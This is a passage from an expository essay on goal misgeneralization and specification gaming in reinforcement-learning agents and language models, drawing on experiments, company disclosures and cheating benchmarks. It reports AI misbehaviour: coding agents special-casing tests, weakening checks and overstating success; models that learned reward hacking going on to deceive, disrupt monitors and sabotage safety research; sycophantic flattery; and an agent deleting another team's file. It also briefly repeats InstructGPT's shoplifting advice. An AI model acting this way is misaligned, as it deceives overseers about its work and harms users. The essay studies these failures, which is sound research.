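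Agents can also learn shortcuts that look more like habits than goals. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze with a green exit and a purple exit. A coloured signal at the start showed which exit brought a reward and which a penalty. An agent that always took the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one could then forget the signal, because its position showed which exit was correct. When they added ice that made agents slip from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the right exit. An agent pursuing the signalled colour would have corrected its course.

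The agents themselves created the correlation between position and exit by settling on two routes. An ordinary classifier cannot create a correlation this way because its answers don't affect the images it receives. *Breaking Habits* (2025) adds that such habits can fail on a different route through the same environment, even if nothing else about it has changed.

An agent can also change its surroundings until they no longer resemble its training environment. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where it gained reward by collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent and destroyed any monster that ran into them. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.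 A second agent, trained in 100-step episodes, had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

### CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun will still collect it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compared a trained agent with a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping or dropping. Over 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the program 55.50%. They thought the agent probably did slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

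Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent was much more likely to learn the intended goal if just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough. Waterbirds had a larger share of exceptions, 5% of each kind of bird, yet ordinary training still left the network unreliable on them. This may be because the network could memorize its few exceptions, only 56 in the smallest group, whereas 2% of the 100,000 CoinRun training levels is 2,000.

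Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. Agents still relied on location when the cheese had appeared at various places near the corner during training, unless those places covered quite a large region.

In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

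A third environment contained keys and chests, and the agent earned reward only by opening a chest, which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The tests had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

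These environments were built to produce wrong goals. The agent that followed its partner to coloured spheres is stronger evidence that wrong goals can arise by accident, because another team had trained it for a different purpose. During training, its partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres. It received no reward for following, but it also had to predict the partner's position, which may have encouraged it to track the partner.

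The agent scored far below a random policy when Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that used the worst possible order. It could observe each penalty as it arrived, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner.

### The same training with another random seed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the choice between the gem and the line, training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They found that when the original images were shrunk for the network, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so the gem may have had an advantage unrelated to its colour. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and used a small, simple maze, which cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

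They then trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, mostly without loss of skill. The same training procedure produced competent agents with different goals.

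Colour channels explain much of this. A digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. If it used green, it would later go to a green line and appear to have learned the shape. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

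The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and looked for unusual behaviour. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, and none of the other 511 did so. If an outcome occurs in a fraction *p* of training runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 1/512, ten runs would have only about a 2% chance of producing the outcome, and it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The rate is also uncertain, since one case in 512 is compatible with anything from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. A small study can miss even a common failure. If ten runs all produce the intended goal, the true rate of wrong goals could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

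Testing the same agent on more levels does not solve this problem, because the uncertainty is about what another training run would produce. A study with three or ten runs can show that a failure is possible, or that a method has a large average effect, but it cannot rule out wrong goals that arise only rarely across runs, and a deployed agent could come from one of those rare runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold if the model is retrained with another seed. They add that repeating such experiments on the largest models would be infeasible.

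Even the typical preference can change between environments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape influenced their later choices more than colour did. They used only one seed per agent, though the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some attraction to the features of the first, an effect that a benchmark with a single stage of training would not show.

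### Finding the levels where two goals conflict

If ambiguous training causes wrong goals, training on situations that remove the ambiguity should help. These situations are hard to find when nobody knows what the proxy goal is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a way to find them automatically. It defines a distinguishing level as one where an agent can do as well as possible on the proxy goal and still fall short on the true goal. For example, if the true goal is to reach the cheese in a maze and the proxy goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually is, most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

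Suppose a share α of training levels is distinguishing and the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy loses reward only on the distinguishing levels, so its average reward falls by at most α. If α is no larger than ε and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, the resulting agent can have the wrong goal. Ordinary training on Waterbirds has the same weakness.

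The proposed method uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level θ and the reward that the agent's policy π earns there. Let *V* be the expected reward. The regret *G* and the training objective are

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta), \qquad \min_{\pi}\max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary, a second part of the training program, searches for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is within reach but away from the corner, so the adversary will tend to choose those levels. Choosing levels with the lowest reward instead could fail, because the adversary might concentrate on mazes that no agent can solve.

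If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every level the adversary could have chosen in training, so its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of those levels. Group DRO is similar, but it requires group labels, whereas the adversary searches for difficult levels itself.

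The researchers tested the idea in three grid environments, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third environment, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner maze, and some at lower shares. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score on each one, was highly robust in all three environments at every share above zero.

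In more complex environments, the best possible score is usually unknown. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret requires the optimal policy, so practical methods approximate it. One approximation uses the highest reward the agent has earned on the level. In keys and chests, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance on distinguishing levels, so this approximation underestimated regret there. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that a related guarantee, that the agent can solve every solvable level, depends on the agent and adversary reaching an equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing only its own strategy.

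The method also assumes that the agent can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. When the original training levels included none, the method worked only if the editing program could create some. Both assumptions are reasonable in a simulated maze. To meet them for the assistant that kept booking restaurants during a pandemic, developers would have had to simulate a pandemic in advance and reward the assistant for arranging video calls.

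Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm, ACE, is more direct evidence for Premise 2. It draws on methods that train several models, or several outputs of one model, to fit the same data in different ways. Researchers had developed these methods outside reinforcement learning, partly to stop classifiers from depending on the simplest feature. After a human chose between its two candidate goals, the ACE agent collected the coin on 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without the human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two goals reached 65.42%. A remedy for shortcuts can therefore change an agent's goal, at least in one game. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to find out why it worked.

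### Whether "goal" is another name for feature reliance

A sceptic could say that these experiments never reveal a goal separate from the features an agent relies on. Agents that seemed to pursue yellow objects were largely responding to one colour channel. The agent that collected keys also chased pictures of keys. Brown and Young predicted their agents' choices well using a ten-variable model that added up a value for each colour and shape, although the agents' network had 4.8 million parameters.

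Shah and colleagues' definition is compatible with this view. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. They also count shortcuts in image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. One of their examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures, so they describe its unintended goal as detecting snow.

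This would make Premise 2 true by definition but much less useful. Calling snow detection a goal does not show that a method that stops a classifier from using snow will also change how an agent behaves over hundreds of steps. The argument would have to rely on Premise 3 for that.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the scepticism further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. A mouse running towards a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three goals. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. This result is weak evidence about larger agents, and they acknowledge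 that the classifier itself might be the problem.

A description of a goal can still be useful if it makes correct predictions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) bases its measure on this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the agent's behaviour on ordinary levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues told them apart by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, which only "move right" would predict. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. No single goal explained both the agent's actions and the critic's estimates, but "move right" correctly predicted the actions.

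Brown and Young tested such predictions more widely. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing object *A* over object *B* depended only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the data, then used them to predict which object in each remaining pair the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, even though the agents had trained with only one object in the maze. This result partly supports both sides, because the scores depend on features, as the sceptic says, but also describe a consistent ordering of destinations. If we knew only that an agent responds to red, we could not tell whether it would approach or avoid a red object.

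The difference matters more for harm. A classifier that relies on the background can mislabel many pictures, but one mistake does not make the next picture harder. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cleared all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. When the researchers removed the minimum regrowth rate, the agent drove the trees to extinction and could not recover.

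The agent did this damage because it had become more skilled. A method can improve worst-group accuracy by making a model rely less on a shortcut, or by making it better at recognizing difficult images in general. Either improvement is useful in a classifier. But making an agent more capable without correcting its wrong goal can lead to worse outcomes, a risk also described in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

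## Recognizing goal misgeneralization in a deployed agent

To check whether a benchmark predicts goal misgeneralization in deployed agents, researchers must first be able to recognize it in those agents. This is easy in CoinRun because researchers know exactly what the agent was rewarded for. With a commercial agent, people outside the company usually see only its behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from a wrong goal, a wrong reward or a lack of skill.

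### The counterfactual reward test

Shah and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, which is what the designers want; the design objective, which is what training scores; and the revealed objective, which is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of a boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing a virtual race. Goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

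To tell them apart, an investigator can ask whether training would have scored the behaviour at least as high as what the designers wanted in that situation. If not, the investigator also has to ask whether the agent could have done what the designers wanted.

| Would training have scored the behaviour at least as high as the intended one? | Could the agent have done what its designers intended? | Label | Example |
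|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Specification gaming | The boat that circles for power-ups |
| No | Yes | Goal misgeneralization | The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin |
| No | No | Incompetence | The sphere-visiting agent with its view upside down |

Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if prompting or a little fine-tuning, relative to the training needed to learn the task from scratch, gets it to do the task well. They also looked for examples where the model does nearly as well as possible at some other non-trivial task, since a single bad action isn't enough to identify a goal.

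The question is counterfactual because the situation may never have come up in training. If the reward is a computer program, as in CoinRun, researchers can run it on the new situation to get the answer. If the reward came from people's judgments, someone has to work out what those people would have said.

### InstructGPT and the grocery store

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested choosing a quiet part of the store, switching bar codes, and bribing or threatening an employee. The answer was competent but clearly harmful, so it looks like goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues speculated that the model had seen mostly innocent questions during fine-tuning, where pursuing the goal "give an informative answer" earned as much reward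 as pursuing the intended one.

By this test, the theft advice is goal misgeneralization if the labellers, the people who compared the model's answers, would have preferred a polite refusal, and specification gaming if they would have preferred the advice. OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, which is evidence for specification gaming. But one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, because only some labellers would have preferred the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear.

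More information about the labellers might not settle it. Suppose 55% of them would prefer a refusal, and training uses one comparison from each of 20 labellers chosen at random. There is about a 25% chance that most of those comparisons favour the theft advice. Training would then have rewarded the advice even though most of the labellers would prefer a refusal.

Whether InstructGPT misgeneralized also depends on whether "the reward" means the labellers' judgment or the score from the reward model, a network that OpenAI trained to predict which answers labellers prefer. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to get high scores from this model. If labellers rarely saw harmful questions, the reward model itself may have learned to favour informative answers to all questions. It would then have given the theft advice a high score, though the labellers would not have.

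### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI disclosed more about the training signal than companies usually do. Its reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

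Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering reply two points higher. If the two signals' weights add up to 1, the candid reply gets the higher combined score only when user ratings have a weight below one third. Above that, training rewards flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

The evidence therefore supports specification gaming. OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage sycophancy, so the ideal objective ruled it out, but the design objective probably rewarded it. This is uncertain because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish the scores. The reward may also explain some of the behaviour better than the rest. Users who liked praise for their essays might still have rated a reply that fed their anger poorly, and nobody outside OpenAI can check.

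It is even unclear whether this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood that it was. But in its initial statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described such ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models.

OpenAI did not recognize the problem before release either. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had no sycophancy figure for this update that a benchmark could have predicted.

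### A habit that spread beyond its reward

In another case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

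Within the Nerdy personality, this is a clear case of a wrong reward. But mentions also increased outside it, where OpenAI had not applied that reward. Some of the model's outputs then went into later training data, so training may have come to encourage the habit there too. The answer to the counterfactual question can therefore differ between two modes of the same product and between stages of training.

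OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The term "goal misgeneralization" doesn't fit the spread of this habit well, because the original reward was wrong and a verbal habit is hardly a goal.

### Coding agents that special-case tests

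Developers often run automated tests to check programs that an agent writes. An agent special-cases a test when it writes code that checks for the test's input and returns the expected output without solving the general problem. For example, if the only test of a sorting program uses the list 3, 1, 2, the agent can write a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input.

Researchers can often recognize this behaviour. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. To detect cheating, they ran hidden tests, used a language model as a judge, and checked for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable,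 and therefore plants exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect their use. These methods show what an agent did, but the counterfactual test also requires knowing how its training tasks were scored.

There is good evidence that training has sometimes rewarded such cheating. Rogero reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, in which they plan to make a checking function always return "true" or to skip the required work on an empty input. If those programs passed, training reinforced the cheating, which makes it specification gaming. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" in this sense, for unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training.

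Telling an agent not to cheat reveals less about why it cheats than one might expect. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. According to Rogero, the rate was still 80% when the prompt said "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. The agent evidently wasn't cheating because it lacked an instruction, but it could have learned to ignore such instructions either because training had rewarded cheating or because passing the tests had always coincided with doing the work in training.

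The difficulty of the task matters too. Suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a program that passes and 0 otherwise. Let *h* be the probability that an honest attempt passes and *c* the probability that the grader catches a special-cased program. Cheating earns more on average when

$$1 - c > h$$

If the grader catches 70% of special-cased programs, cheating earns an average reward of 0.3. Honest attempts earn more than that on easy tasks, where they pass 90% of the time, but less on hard tasks, where they pass 20% of the time. An agent that cheats only on hard tasks is therefore doing what this grader rewards. If it also cheats on easy tasks, it has carried the behaviour to tasks where honest work would have earned more.

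Consistent with this, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 test of agents that use software tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still solve the task honestly. On the hardest tasks, the label also depends on which honest behaviour the investigator has in mind, because an agent that lacks the skill to solve a problem could still have reported that it had failed.

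An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closer to identifying a goal. Rogero reports that the researchers fine-tuned the model o3 on claims about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred, then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. As its original training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. If the grader had been right on every training task, "satisfy the grader" would be a proxy goal like going right in CoinRun. If the grader had sometimes accepted bad work, training would have rewarded o3 for satisfying the grader without doing the task. Only a record of the grader's errors can show which happened.

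The research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Specification gaming is the best-supported label for special-casing when a developer's graders are known to have accepted it, but this is usually unknown for a particular deployed agent.

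### Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack during the kind of reinforcement learning used to produce its commercial models. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

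The cheating is specification gaming, because it earned reward. The sabotage is harder to classify. If no training task rewarded sabotage, the models did not learn it directly from a flawed reward. But it does not meet the definition of goal misgeneralization either, because that requires the training reward to have been correct. A flawed reward taught the models to cheat, and they generalized from cheating to other behaviours, including sabotage.

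In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include a statement that reward hacking is acceptable. Models trained this way could still earn reward by cheating, but the other misbehaviour was less of a problem. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on what its instructions permitted at the time, so a record of rewards is incomplete without the prompts. Rogero notes that the technique has gaps and that researchers do not understand well why it works.

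Researchers can make classification easier by putting the scoring rule in the task itself. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used a model to generate single-prompt tasks that describe the job, the available commands and how the reward will be calculated, so anyone who reads the prompt can answer the counterfactual question. Outsiders rarely get to see the scoring rules used in commercial training.

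### The same cheating rate from different causes

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, and was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

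The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be sampling error, although smaller gaps may be. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The models clearly behave differently in these scenarios, but the rates do not show why.

In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that speeds up software development, and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan would count this run as cheating whichever of three possible causes it had. The training tasks may have scored only the amount of space freed, which would mean the reward was wrong. Perhaps the scoring was correct but every cache in training belonged to the agent alone, so "free up space" and "free up space that nobody needs" earned the same reward. Or the agent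 may have been unable to find out whether anyone was using the file.

Other evaluators also define cheating by what the agent does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Evaluators can therefore measure cheating without access to training, but "reward hacking" can then refer to a behaviour in one study and the cause of a behaviour in another.

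The rate of cheating can also change while the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw an empty record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted, an increase that no difference in training can explain.

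Similarly, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, by making the test environment harder to exploit. These figures imply that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8% with no change to the models. A low rate may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity to cheat, so comparisons between tests have to account for how easy each one is to exploit.

The cause of an agent's misbehavior affects what we can predict about its behavior in other settings. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings. That is plausible if the agent has learned a general preference for passing checks. But an agent that deleted a file because it could not tell who was using it might behave well in a high-stakes setting with clear ownership records.

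### The records that outsiders lack

To apply the counterfactual test, an investigator needs to know which situations an agent encountered in training and how its actions there were scored. Companies rarely publish either. If people scored the actions, the investigator would also need to know what instructions the labellers received and how often they disagreed.

Estimating how common a failure is also requires knowing the total amount of use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions there were in total. If the 217 reward hacking cases were the only ones in 10,000 sessions, the rate would be about 2.2%, compared with about 0.02% in a million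 sessions.

The essay of the same title attributes complaints as varied as disabled tests and deleted files to a single property it calls reward hacking. The complaints do not support a diagnosis that specific, because a user can see that an agent deleted files but not whether training would have rewarded it for doing so.

These gaps limit what anyone can claim about how well a benchmark predicts goal misgeneralization. Suppose that agents cheat in 10% of runs, and that a new training method that succeeded on a confound benchmark halves the cheating caused by misgeneralized goals. If those goals cause 8 of the 10 percentage points, the cheating rate falls to 6%. If they cause only 1 point, it falls to 9.5%, and an outsider might conclude that the method failed to transfer. If the developer repaired its graders at the same time, the rate could fall sharply even if the method did nothing.

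A researcher without access to training records can still claim that a benchmark predicts an observable behaviour, such as how often agents special-case tests. To claim that it predicts goal misgeneralization, they would need a developer to score a sample of the bad behaviour and what the agent should have done instead, using the same standards as in training.

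## Confound experiments on language models

Researchers who build their own training data know exactly what it rewards, so they do not depend on a company's records. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) used this control to make one of the strongest recent cases for transfer. They argue that learning from spurious correlations already makes language models flatter users and write overlong answers, and that it could cause severe goal misgeneralization in future systems. They also propose a remedy, tie training, and explain mathematically why it should work. This matters for Premise 3 because a developer could use such an explanation to predict how a method's effect will change in a new setting.

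### How preference training works

Direct preference optimization (DPO), like InstructGPT's training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person has marked as better, but it needs no separate reward model. To analyze it, Moya and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features, φ. Causal features, such as accuracy, determine how good the answer is, while spurious ones, such as length, do not. The model scores an answer with a weighted sum of its features, and the loss for one pair is

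$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\tilde{\theta}^{\top}\Delta\phi\right)$$

Here Δφ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and θ̃ is how much training has changed the weights. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and σ maps any number to a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one grows.

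Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences. An ideal model would therefore learn to give those features no weight. The assumption also makes the reward correct. If people preferred the longer of two equally good answers, a model's habit of writing long answers would be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization.

### Two ways for a spurious feature to gain weight

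While the weights stay close to their starting values, a simpler formula approximates the loss, and Moya and colleagues solved for the weights that minimize it. With one causal feature *c* and one spurious feature *s*, their solution reduces to

$$\tilde{\theta}_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{A\,m_s - B\,m_c}{AD - B^2}$$

On average, the preferred answer has *m_c* more of feature *c* and *m_s* more of feature *s* than the other answer. *A* and *D* are the mean squared differences in *c* and *s*, and *B* is the mean product of the two differences.

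The term with *m_s* describes a mean difference. If preferred answers are longer on average, training starts to favour length from its first step.

The term with *B* describes leakage from the causal feature, which can occur even if preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. The approximate loss is lowest when the preferred answer outscores the rejected one by the same margin in every pair. Suppose preferred answers are longer in pairs with a large difference in accuracy and shorter in the other pairs. A small penalty on length then makes the margins more even, so the model learns an unjustified penalty on long answers. The two terms can cancel, but only by coincidence.

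In an invented example, let *A* and *D* be 1, *B* be 0.2, *m_c* be 0.05 and *m_s* be 0.04. The spurious feature then gets 71% as much weight as the causal one. If the spurious feature's average difference reversed in deployment, so that preferred answers had less of it, their average lead would shrink by 73%.

The number of training pairs does not appear in the formula. More pairs from the same source estimate the same averages more precisely, so the model gets closer to the same wrong weight. That weight does no harm as long as the correlation holds. Moya and colleagues therefore split a model's shortfall in deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow, and an error from the changed correlation, which does not.

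### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. In tie training, developers add ties to the ordinary preference pairs and randomly label one answer in each tie as "preferred". The loss function stays the same.

Random labels can reduce a model's preference for longer answers, because DPO makes larger corrections when the model is more wrong. Suppose a model gives the longer of two equally good answers a 70% chance of being preferred. A label favouring the longer answer produces a correction towards length proportional to 0.3, while a label favouring the shorter one produces a correction away from length proportional to 0.7. On average, the model moves towards giving each answer a 50% chance, where the corrections cancel out. The corrections do not directly change the weights on causal features, because the two answers do not differ in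 those features.

Moya and colleagues also derived how much the weights shrink. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, λ₀ the mean square of the spurious differences in those pairs, and σ² the same quantity in the ties. If these quantities are equal for every spurious feature and the features vary independently, then

$$\frac{\text{spurious weight with ties}}{\text{spurious weight without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

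If σ² is five times λ₀, turning 10% of the training pairs into ties cuts the spurious weight to at most 64% of its original size, and turning 30% into ties cuts it to at most 32%. In the invented example, 30% ties would lower the spurious feature's weight from 71% to 20% of the causal feature's weight. Reversing the correlation would then shrink the preferred answers' average lead by 28% instead of 73%.

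Premise 3 allows this correction, as it does the transport formula, but a developer can use the correction only if they know which features are spurious and how much they vary.

### A neural network and a hotel task

In experiments with log-linear models, which score answers by weighted sums as the theory assumes, the spurious weights matched the predictions. Moya and colleagues then tested a neural network model on inputs in which a fixed random network had mixed the causal and spurious features together. After training on ordinary pairs, the model chose the better option only about 25% of the time when the correlation was reversed, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, but rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training data.

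Tie training reduced the network's reliance on the spurious features but did not eliminate it. Without ties, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when those features pointed to the better option than when they pointed to the worse one. With ties, the gap was about 45 points.

In the language model task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, recommends one of two hotels. A hotel's true quality depends on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, don't affect quality but were correlated with it in training, with a correlation strength of 0.99. The model trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with ties added to make up 30% of the data.

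In informative ties, one of two nearly equal hotels had the best possible spurious details and the other had the worst, in random order. In uninformative ties, the spurious details followed quality as usual, so they differed little between the two hotels. The table gives the accuracy of each version on 2,000 test pairs.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
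|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| With informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Informative ties did much better on the reversed test than the other kind, even though both added the same number of pairs, so extra training data alone does not explain the gain. In a separate set of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11.4 points when ties made up just 10% of the data, about half the gain when they made up 50%.

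With informative ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. A weakened shortcut can produce this result. Suppose a model scores each hotel by its true quality plus half the quality suggested by the spurious details. With the correlation reversed, a hotel that is 2 points better looks 2 points worse, so it still leads by 1 point and the model chooses correctly. With the correlation removed, a hotel that is 1 point better may happen to look 4 points worse, so it trails by 1 point and the model chooses wrongly. The reversed test can therefore miss a shortcut that is weaker than the model's response to true quality.

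Removing the correlation is the better test for such a remaining shortcut. On that test, the two kinds of tie were only 1 point apart, which could be chance with 2,000 test pairs. The experiment is good evidence that ties reduce reliance on planted features, but weaker evidence that informative ties are much better than the other kind.

### From planted correlations to real preference data

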